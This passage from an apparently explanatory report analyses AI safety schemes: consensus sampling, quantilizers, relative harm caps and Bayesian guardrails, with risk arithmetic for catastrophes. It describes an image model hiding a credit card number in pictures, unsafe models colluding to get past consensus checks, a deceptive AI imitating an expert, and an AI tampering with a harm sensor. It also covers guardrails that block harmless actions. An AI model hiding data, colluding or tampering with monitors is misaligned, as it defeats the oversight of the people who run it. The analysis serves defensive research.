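| Attempts allowed (R) | No answer | Harmful answer | Limit on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 0.23% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.25% | 1.0% |

Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off between worst-case risk and failure to answer. With s = 1 and R = 1, consensus sampling gives each answer the lowest probability that any model assigns it, as the cautious imitator does. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a human, while consensus sampling gives no answer.

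Consensus sampling was tested on 30 requests for pictures. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the same image model, and the third hid a 67-bit credit card number in each picture. The method never returned a picture with a hidden number. With one attempt per request, it returned nothing for 37% of requests, but with four attempts it returned a picture every time. This was an easy case because the two ordinary sources came from one model and so agreed perfectly. With only 30 requests, the true failure rate could also be as high as 12%.

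Independent language models agree much less, especially in long texts, where small differences in style add up. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2 (on a scale where 1 means identical), the chance of no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. Bringing this limit below 1% takes 44 attempts, which raises the multiple to 44. For long texts the overlap may be close to zero, and the method would then almost never answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the answer with short hints from larger ones. They also expect more overlap in tasks with short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions.

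Repeated use weakens the protection too. Each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret. For R = 3 that is 2 bits, so 34 answers could in theory reveal the whole credit card number.

Models can also share a fault. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how often four language models from different families were right when they all gave the same answer. They were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. The errors were mistakes about facts and reasoning, not attempts to cause harm, but they still show that agreement between separately developed models is weak evidence when the models have similar training. The same concern applies to a cautious imitator built from an ensemble.

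### Removing the option of no answer

A follow-up from late 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), changes consensus sampling so that it always answers. If all R attempts fail, the new version shortlists the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the probabilities from every model except the s that gave it the lowest, and it returns the answer with the highest total. The limit on harmful answers becomes

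$$R \times \text{average risk of the safe models} \;+\; (1-Z)^R \times \rho$$

where ρ is the chance that an answer chosen in this way is harmful. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the added term as negligible when R is large. But (1 − Z)^R is the rate at which the original method fails to answer, and in the follow-up's own tests that rate was between 72% and 83%. If the safe models cause a certain harm once in a billion times, the added term could be hundreds of millions of times larger than that.

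The tests used real models' outputs for the safe models and simulated the unsafe ones. When unsafe models were in the minority, the new method returned a safe model's answer 83% of the time and an unsafe model's answer 17% of the time. The original method returned a safe model's answer 20% of the time and nothing 72% of the time, so it returned an unsafe model's answer only about 8% of the time. When the unsafe models worked together, the original returned an unsafe model's answer about 16% of the time, compared with about 32% for the new method.

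## Whether a finite multiple still permits catastrophe

Capping an AI's harm at a finite multiple of a human's can still permit catastrophe, even if designers know the human baseline exactly. People have some chance of causing a catastrophe. The cap allows the AI a multiple of that chance, and the AI may make far more decisions than any person could.

Let p be the chance that a single human decision causes a catastrophe, and let the AI make T decisions under a multiple of m for each. Adding up the caps on the separate decisions gives:

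$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of catastrophes}] \;\le\; m \times p \times T$$

The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be higher than this number, so a bound of 0.1 means a chance of at most 10%. A bound of 1 or more doesn't limit the chance at all.

| Multiple | Human chance per decision | Decisions | Bound | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 billion | 0.00001 | At most 1 in 100,000 |
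| 100 | 1 in a trillion | 1 billion | 0.1 | At most 10% |
| 100 | 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 100 | No guarantee |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1,000 | No guarantee |

A bound of 1,000 catastrophes is a maximum, and the AI may cause far less harm than that. The formula assumes that a single decision can cause a catastrophe, and that the human's chance of causing one is p in every situation the AI meets. If a catastrophe takes a series of decisions, the multiple compounds with each one, which makes the bound much looser.

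### How likely people are to cause a catastrophe

Published estimates of the chance that humans cause a catastrophe are far from zero. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least ten million people by 2045. The experts' median answer was 5%, according to Harvard Kennedy School.

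*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament that covered nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the overall risk this century at 1 in 6, with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI.

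Suppose an AI took over every decision that people now make, in the same situations. Then p × T would be roughly the chance that people would have caused the catastrophe themselves. The cap would guarantee nothing once the multiple reached the figure in the last column.

| Event | Who estimated it | Chance | Multiple at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | Experts | 5% | 20 |
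| Catastrophe by 2100 | Experts | 20% | 5 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | 9% | 11 |
| Extinction by 2100 | Experts | 6% | 17 |
| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 1% | 100 |
| Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic this century | Ord | 3.3% | 30 |

These figures are very uncertain. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views, even though participants in the tournament had incentives to share their best arguments. Specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers in *The Precipice*, the book behind the interview, as precise. According to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

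The broad estimates also include the danger from AI itself, which doesn't belong in a baseline of people acting without AI. Subtracting Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from the total of 1 in 6 leaves about 1 in 15. With that baseline, a multiple of 15 would still make the cap worthless for an AI that runs everything.

Few designers would choose all of humanity as the baseline, though, and most human decisions carry almost no catastrophic risk. A 5% chance of nuclear catastrophe over 21 years is about 0.24% a year. If eight billion people each make 100 decisions a day, the average chance that a decision causes such a catastrophe is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸. An AI that made a billion such decisions a day, capped at 100 times that risk per decision, would have at most a 0.03% chance per year of causing a nuclear catastrophe.

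The result is very different if the risk comes from a small group of people. If 1,000 officials account for all of it and each also makes 100 decisions a day, the chance per decision is about 7 in 100 billion, or eight million times the average for humanity. An AI that replaced those officials under the same multiple of 100 could have up to a 24% chance per year of causing a nuclear catastrophe.

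A careful baseline is therefore a good defence for an AI that does ordinary work, but it is much less reassuring for one that advises on nuclear strategy or designs viruses, because careful and competent people already take serious risks in those fields. Designers also can't measure the risk of an event that has never happened. Roughly 100 billion people have lived without anyone causing extinction, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 100 billion on the chance per lifetime. But this estimate is unreliable, because hardly any of those people had the means to cause extinction, and nobody would be alive to make the estimate if one of them had succeeded.

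### Many decisions and many copies

Small risks are easy to misjudge when they repeat. The physicist Adrian Kent found an example in the debate about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American particle accelerator. Some people feared that its collisions might create a particle capable of converting the Earth into exotic matter. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to put the risk below 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life, and added that it would be safe to run for 500 million years.

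*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) pointed out that the second statement doesn't follow from the first. 500 million years contain 50 million ten-year periods, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1. The evidence was therefore consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during those years.

An AI can complete a similar number of trials very quickly. If the human chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion per decision and the multiple is 10, the total risk stays below one in a million for only 100,000 decisions. An AI that answered one question a day from each of a billion people would make that many decisions in about nine seconds.

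The risk is much lower if people rarely use the AI. With the same human chance of catastrophe and a multiple of 100, an AI that made only 1,000 decisions would have at most a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe. But people are likely to save such an AI for their most important problems, where the human chance of catastrophe may also be higher.

A lifetime cap stops the multiple from compounding when a disaster needs a long series of steps, but it doesn't remove the effect of scale. A human who made a billion decisions, each with a one in a trillion chance of catastrophe, would have about a one in 1,000 chance of causing one. A lifetime cap of 100 times that risk would still allow an AI a 10% chance of causing one.

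Copies of an AI can also fail together. The bound on the expected number of catastrophes holds whether or not their errors are correlated, but many small errors can together do much more harm than the total they would do separately.

Suppose each of 1,000 electrical substations has an operator who shuts it down by mistake on one day in 10,000. If the operators err independently, all 1,000 substations will practically never fail on the same day. Now replace the operators with copies of an AI capped at ten times the human error rate, so that each copy may shut down its substation on one day in 1,000. If the copies all use the same random draw, they may shut down all 1,000 substations together about once every three years. Every copy stays within its cap, and the average number of shutdowns is only ten times what it was, but a grid that survives a single failure may collapse when all its substations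 fail at once.

Giving each copy its own random draw would make such a collapse almost impossible on a normal day, but it wouldn't help when people often make mistakes. If a severe storm raises the operators' error rate to 10%, about 100 of the 1,000 substations will fail under human control. A multiple of ten then allows each copy to fail with certainty, so the whole grid can go down.

Designers could treat everything the copies do as one joint decision and cap the harm from it. The cap would then cover the collapse of the grid, but it would also limit the copies' ability to coordinate in useful ways that human operators would never achieve.

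### Harm without a ceiling

Even a tiny chance of catastrophe can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose one human decision in a million kills one person and one in a trillion kills all eight billion. The single deaths contribute 0.000001 expected deaths per decision and the catastrophe contributes 0.008, which is 8,000 times as much. If an AI's expected harm per decision is capped at 100 times a human's, an AI making a billion of these decisions could cause up to 800 million expected deaths from catastrophe alone.

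Kent made a similar calculation for the collider. With a world population of six billion, a risk of 2 in 100 million still allows 120 expected deaths. A second group of physicists had bounds as high as 1 in 100,000 on their most cautious assumptions, which allows 60,000 expected deaths. They first said that even weaker bounds left a comfortable margin of error. They withdrew such remarks after Kent's criticism, but still thought that theoretical arguments alone showed the collider was safe.

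Kent compared the risk with existing policy on radiation hazards and concluded that the acceptable risk of destroying humanity is at most about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. This figure gives no weight to future generations and assumes a high tolerance for risk. Counting future lives could make the limit many orders of magnitude lower. An AI with 100 times a human's chance of destroying humanity would meet Kent's limit only if the human's chance were below 10⁻¹⁷ per year.

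People have accepted much larger risks. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that the first atomic bomb tests would have been called off if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up on the spot. Even so, the story is some evidence of what a senior scientist considered tolerable in wartime.

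Whether Kent's limit is a fair standard for an AI depends on what would happen without the AI. The collider was optional, so all of its risk was new. If an AI replaces a person whose decisions are dangerous, its risk should be compared with that person's. But much of what an AI does would otherwise not be done. If an AI makes a billion decisions in place of a person's thousand, almost all of its risk is additional, even with a multiple of one per decision.

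A cap at a finite multiple of the human's expected harm holds whenever that expected harm is finite, even if harm has no upper limit. A commenter on quantilizers therefore went too far in arguing that the guarantee disappears whenever harm is unbounded. Severity is still a concern, because a finite cap can be enormous.

One way to measure severity is by how much of what people value would be lost. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an AI's performance with two values. The *baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI. The *orthogonal value* is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a random rearrangement of the world's contents. The closer an AI's performance falls to the orthogonal value, the more of the benefits of past human activity it has undone. A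 robot that knocks over a vase barely lowers performance toward that value, while an AI that dismantles civilization lowers it most of the way, and a malicious AI could do worse still.

This definition separates accidents from disasters, but it uses average performance. An AI that has a 10% chance of falling to the orthogonal value and otherwise leaves things unchanged has an average only a tenth of the way down the scale. If its successes were valuable enough, its average could be above the baseline. A cost function doesn't let successes cancel disasters, so a relative harm cap is better suited to limiting a small chance of catastrophe.

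### The trade-off with usefulness

Keeping the multiple low reduces the risk, but it also limits what the AI can achieve. If a human would accomplish a task once in a trillion attempts, an AI needs a multiple of at least 500 billion for an even chance of success. With that multiple, a disaster that is equally rare among human actions could also have an even chance of happening.

An AI with a small multiple could make many attempts instead. Let s be the human's chance of success per attempt and d the human's chance of causing a disaster. An AI that uses its full multiple to raise the chance of success needs 1/(ms) attempts, on average, per success. The expected number of disasters in that many attempts is at most

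$$m\,d \times \frac{1}{m\,s} = \frac{d}{s}$$

The multiple cancels out of the ratio of disasters to successes. If success and disaster are equally rare for humans, the cap allows the AI one disaster per success, whether it makes a few attempts with a huge multiple or many with a small one. If humans succeed once in 1,000 attempts and cause a disaster once in a trillion, the cap allows one disaster per billion successes.

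The actual risk also depends on the score. If the score ranks disasters low, a quantilizer causes fewer of them than this bound allows. If selecting by score raises the chance of success by less than the full multiple, the AI needs more attempts per success, so the bound on disasters per success rises.

These calculations suggest using capped AIs for tasks that people already accomplish fairly often. If a researcher succeeds on 5% of attempts, a multiple of ten could raise that to 50%. If the human risk of disaster is one in a trillion per attempt, the AI's would be at most one in 100 billion. Many valuable jobs are like this, including testing software and searching for promising drugs.

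**The risk is higher when all the high-scoring plans are very harmful.** Suppose people are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the ten best-scoring plans are all disastrous. A 0.1-quantilizer then causes a disaster 10% of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer always does. Raising q makes the AI safer only by adding more mediocre plans to the ones it chooses from.

One analyst considered a variant that picks among actions whose scores are within a set percentage of the maximum. This avoids mediocre plans, but it is more likely to leave only dangerous ones. The analyst also suggested choosing a goal with an easy, safe solution. For example, designers could ask for a single paper clip, limit the score to one, and leave the AI some steel and the tools to shape it. Many safe plans would then reach nearly the top score. The suggestion works for a paper clip because people already know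 how to make one, but it is harder to apply to a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

### A quantilizer as an optimizer with a few bits

Another online critic argued that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits. If so, a quantilizer would be only as safe as a very capable AI that can send a short message.

| Multiple (1/q) | Bits |
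|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 1 million | 19.9 |
| 1 trillion | 39.9 |

One part of the argument shows that the optimizer does at least as well. It uses a fixed list of strategies that a computer generates by sampling from the baseline. About one in every 1/q strategies is in the top fraction q, so one almost certainly appears in the first 10/q entries. The optimizer can specify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant.

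The critic assumes that the baseline favours short programs, so the best strategy that fits in n bits has at least 2^−(n+c) of the baseline's probability, for some constant c. A quantilizer that samples from a top fraction of that size must choose this strategy or one that scores at least as well.

According to the critic, MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and were generally dissatisfied with the idea. The critic therefore judged quantilizers a failure. A 40-bit message is only five characters of ordinary text, but if it can refer to any strategy on a list of a trillion, it may be enough to select one that no human would find.

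The second part of the argument doesn't apply to a human baseline. People don't choose actions by running random short programs, so a dangerous strategy that takes only 40 bits to describe may be far less likely than one in a trillion among human actions. A quantilizer over human actions would then rarely choose it, while a bit-limited optimizer could choose it every time. The constant also matters, because every extra bit doubles the multiple. An extra 20 bits, which may matter little when comparing scores, raise the limit on harm about a million times.

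The first part does apply, so a small multiple allows little selection. With a multiple of 100, the AI has fewer than seven bits of selection to improve on a random human action.

Jermyn reached a similar conclusion about quantilizers built from language models in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. One could prompt a model trained on human writing to describe how a good person would accomplish some task, sample many answers, and keep the best. With a single sample, the system would be about as safe as a person. It would be very unlikely to take over the world, but equally unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry.

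Asking the model to imitate an extremely capable person would improve the answers but also make them more dangerous. A brilliant biologist might invent a useful technology that also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. Taking the best of many samples would increase both the quality and the danger. The system might imitate a biologist more capable than any alive today, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Jermyn also noted that this is expensive, because each additional bit of selection doubles the number of samples. A developer could probably gain more by training a larger model for longer.

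Jermyn doubted that quantilizing adds much to the model it starts from, because a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. One commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that optimize without imitating people, since they are meant to be safer than those systems. The commenter considered them useful where the imitated behaviour is safe and light filtering is enough, and was more worried that the training data might not be safe to begin with. The heavy computation might also be avoidable, for example by training a second model on the filtered answers.

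Another commenter suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training data, so that its idea of good biology research would gradually improve. If each round kept the better half of the previous round's outputs, 20 rounds would leave roughly the top millionth of the original distribution. The multiple would be about a million, the same as selecting that fraction in one step. The commenter didn't know whether this would be safer. Jermyn replied that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but wasn't very reassured, because there could be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

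### Capping the probability of harm itself

An AI can also refuse to act when it isn't sure that an action is safe. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for instance, can defer to its mentor. If it is 95% pessimistic, it plans for the worst case among world-models to which it assigns a total probability of 95%.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of caution to set an absolute cap on the probability of harm. A separate check, the *guardrail*, blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above a chosen threshold. For safety, it takes this estimate from whichever still-plausible theory gives the highest chance of harm.

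Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. The committee can instead act on the highest risk that any member predicts, because the true risk can't be higher than that. Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail gives each a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrives.

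Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in a million |
| B | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 2 |

The weighted average is about 1 in 200. The guardrail bases its cautious estimate only on credible theories, which it selects using the cautious imitator's rule with its fraction α. With α = 0.05, it keeps A and B, and its estimate is 1 in 1,000. Lowering α to 0.005 adds C and raises the estimate to 1 in 2.

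The main theorem says how small α has to be. Let δ be the chance of failure that designers will accept, and let w be the weight of the true theory before any data arrives. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{kept theories}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory})$$

A simpler rule works when the data are independent samples from one fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted chance of harm and uses the theory with the largest product, which is C in this example. With enough data, this theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an AI that acts in the world changes the data it receives.

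Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simple game. An agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten options with different average rewards, which it could learn about by trying the options. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, and sometimes did worse on both safety and reward. The simpler rule was about as restrictive as a very small α.

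The game also shows how risk accumulates. With a threshold of 10%, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each together carry a 93% chance of an explosion. An AI that makes a billion decisions would need a threshold of one in a quadrillion per decision to keep its total risk below one in a million.

Such strict limits make overcaution a serious problem. Suppose designers want a failure chance of at most one in a billion, and the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million. Then α must be below one in a quadrillion, so a single theory with roughly that much weight could block an action by predicting disaster. Some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data the AI has seen. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help, but leave the problem open.

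The method has other demanding requirements:

- Designers have to specify what counts as harm, perhaps in ordinary language, with each possible interpretation treated as a separate theory.
- The true theory has to be among the candidates.
- A computer has to estimate the weights and search for the most worried plausible theory before each action.
- The estimates have to remain reliable when the AI proposing the actions has learned to look for errors in them.

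The guardrail may be able to block one kind of deception, in which an AI tampers with the sensor that records harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensor records harm. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so a cautious guardrail is likely to keep both. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

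An absolute cap is the better tool for a known catastrophe, since it doesn't depend on how dangerous people are. A relative cap also covers harms that nobody has thought to specify. Designers could use both by blocking actions that seem too risky and quantilizing over the rest. But if the guardrail removes a fraction f of the human baseline and the quantilizer samples only from what remains, the multiple rises to

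$$\frac{1}{q\,(1-f)}$$

With q = 0.1, a guardrail that blocks half of what people do raises the multiple from 10 to 20, and one that blocks 99.9% raises it to 10,000. To keep the original multiple, the AI would sometimes have to do nothing.

### Whether a conservative AI could lower existential risk

An AI that is safe because it does very little leaves the world exposed to other dangers. When proposing the quantilizer, Taylor asked how an organization with a superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent to drastically reduce existential risk, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. Taylor left the question open and suggested first working out which capabilities would be enough for this.

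A relative harm cap is poorly suited to the task of shutting down every rogue project. People have no record of doing this, so the AI would need either a very large multiple or very many attempts. The plans most likely to succeed might also involve breaking into computer systems or taking control of key industries, which are among the actions the cap is supposed to keep rare. The human chance of disaster could then be at least as high as the human chance of success.

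MIRI mentioned a possible way around this, which it called targeted impact. Designers would specify a limited domain in which the AI must have little impact, and let it have a large impact elsewhere. For instance, an AI that designs vaccines might be free to transform public health through its vaccines but not to affect the world by other means. Jermyn could not see how this improved on ordinary quantilization, since both methods appeared to place the same condition on the AI's actions.

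In their earlier paper, Marklund and colleagues proved that an AI kept close to harmless behaviour can improve on the starting point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement. They consider reducing risk without giving up capability an important open problem. One possible solution is to let the AI keep learning what people want while it works, by receiving feedback and asking about outcomes it is unsure of. This would move some way back towards value alignment.

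A capped AI is more likely to help with work that people already do well but too slowly. It could look for security holes in the software that protects dangerous materials, check safety research for mistakes, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. This work would not end the danger from other AI projects, but people succeed at it often enough that a small multiple of their success rate would be useful.

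The AI's benefit has to exceed the risk it adds. Suppose the AI makes a billion decisions, each with up to 100 times a human's one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe. Its total risk could then be as high as 10%. If the tournament's experts are right that the world faces a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, the AI would have to cut that risk by more than half to be sure of doing more good than harm. If the superforecasters' 9% is right, even removing the whole risk wouldn't be enough. With only a million decisions, the AI's risk would be at most 0.01%, and a far smaller benefit would justify using it.
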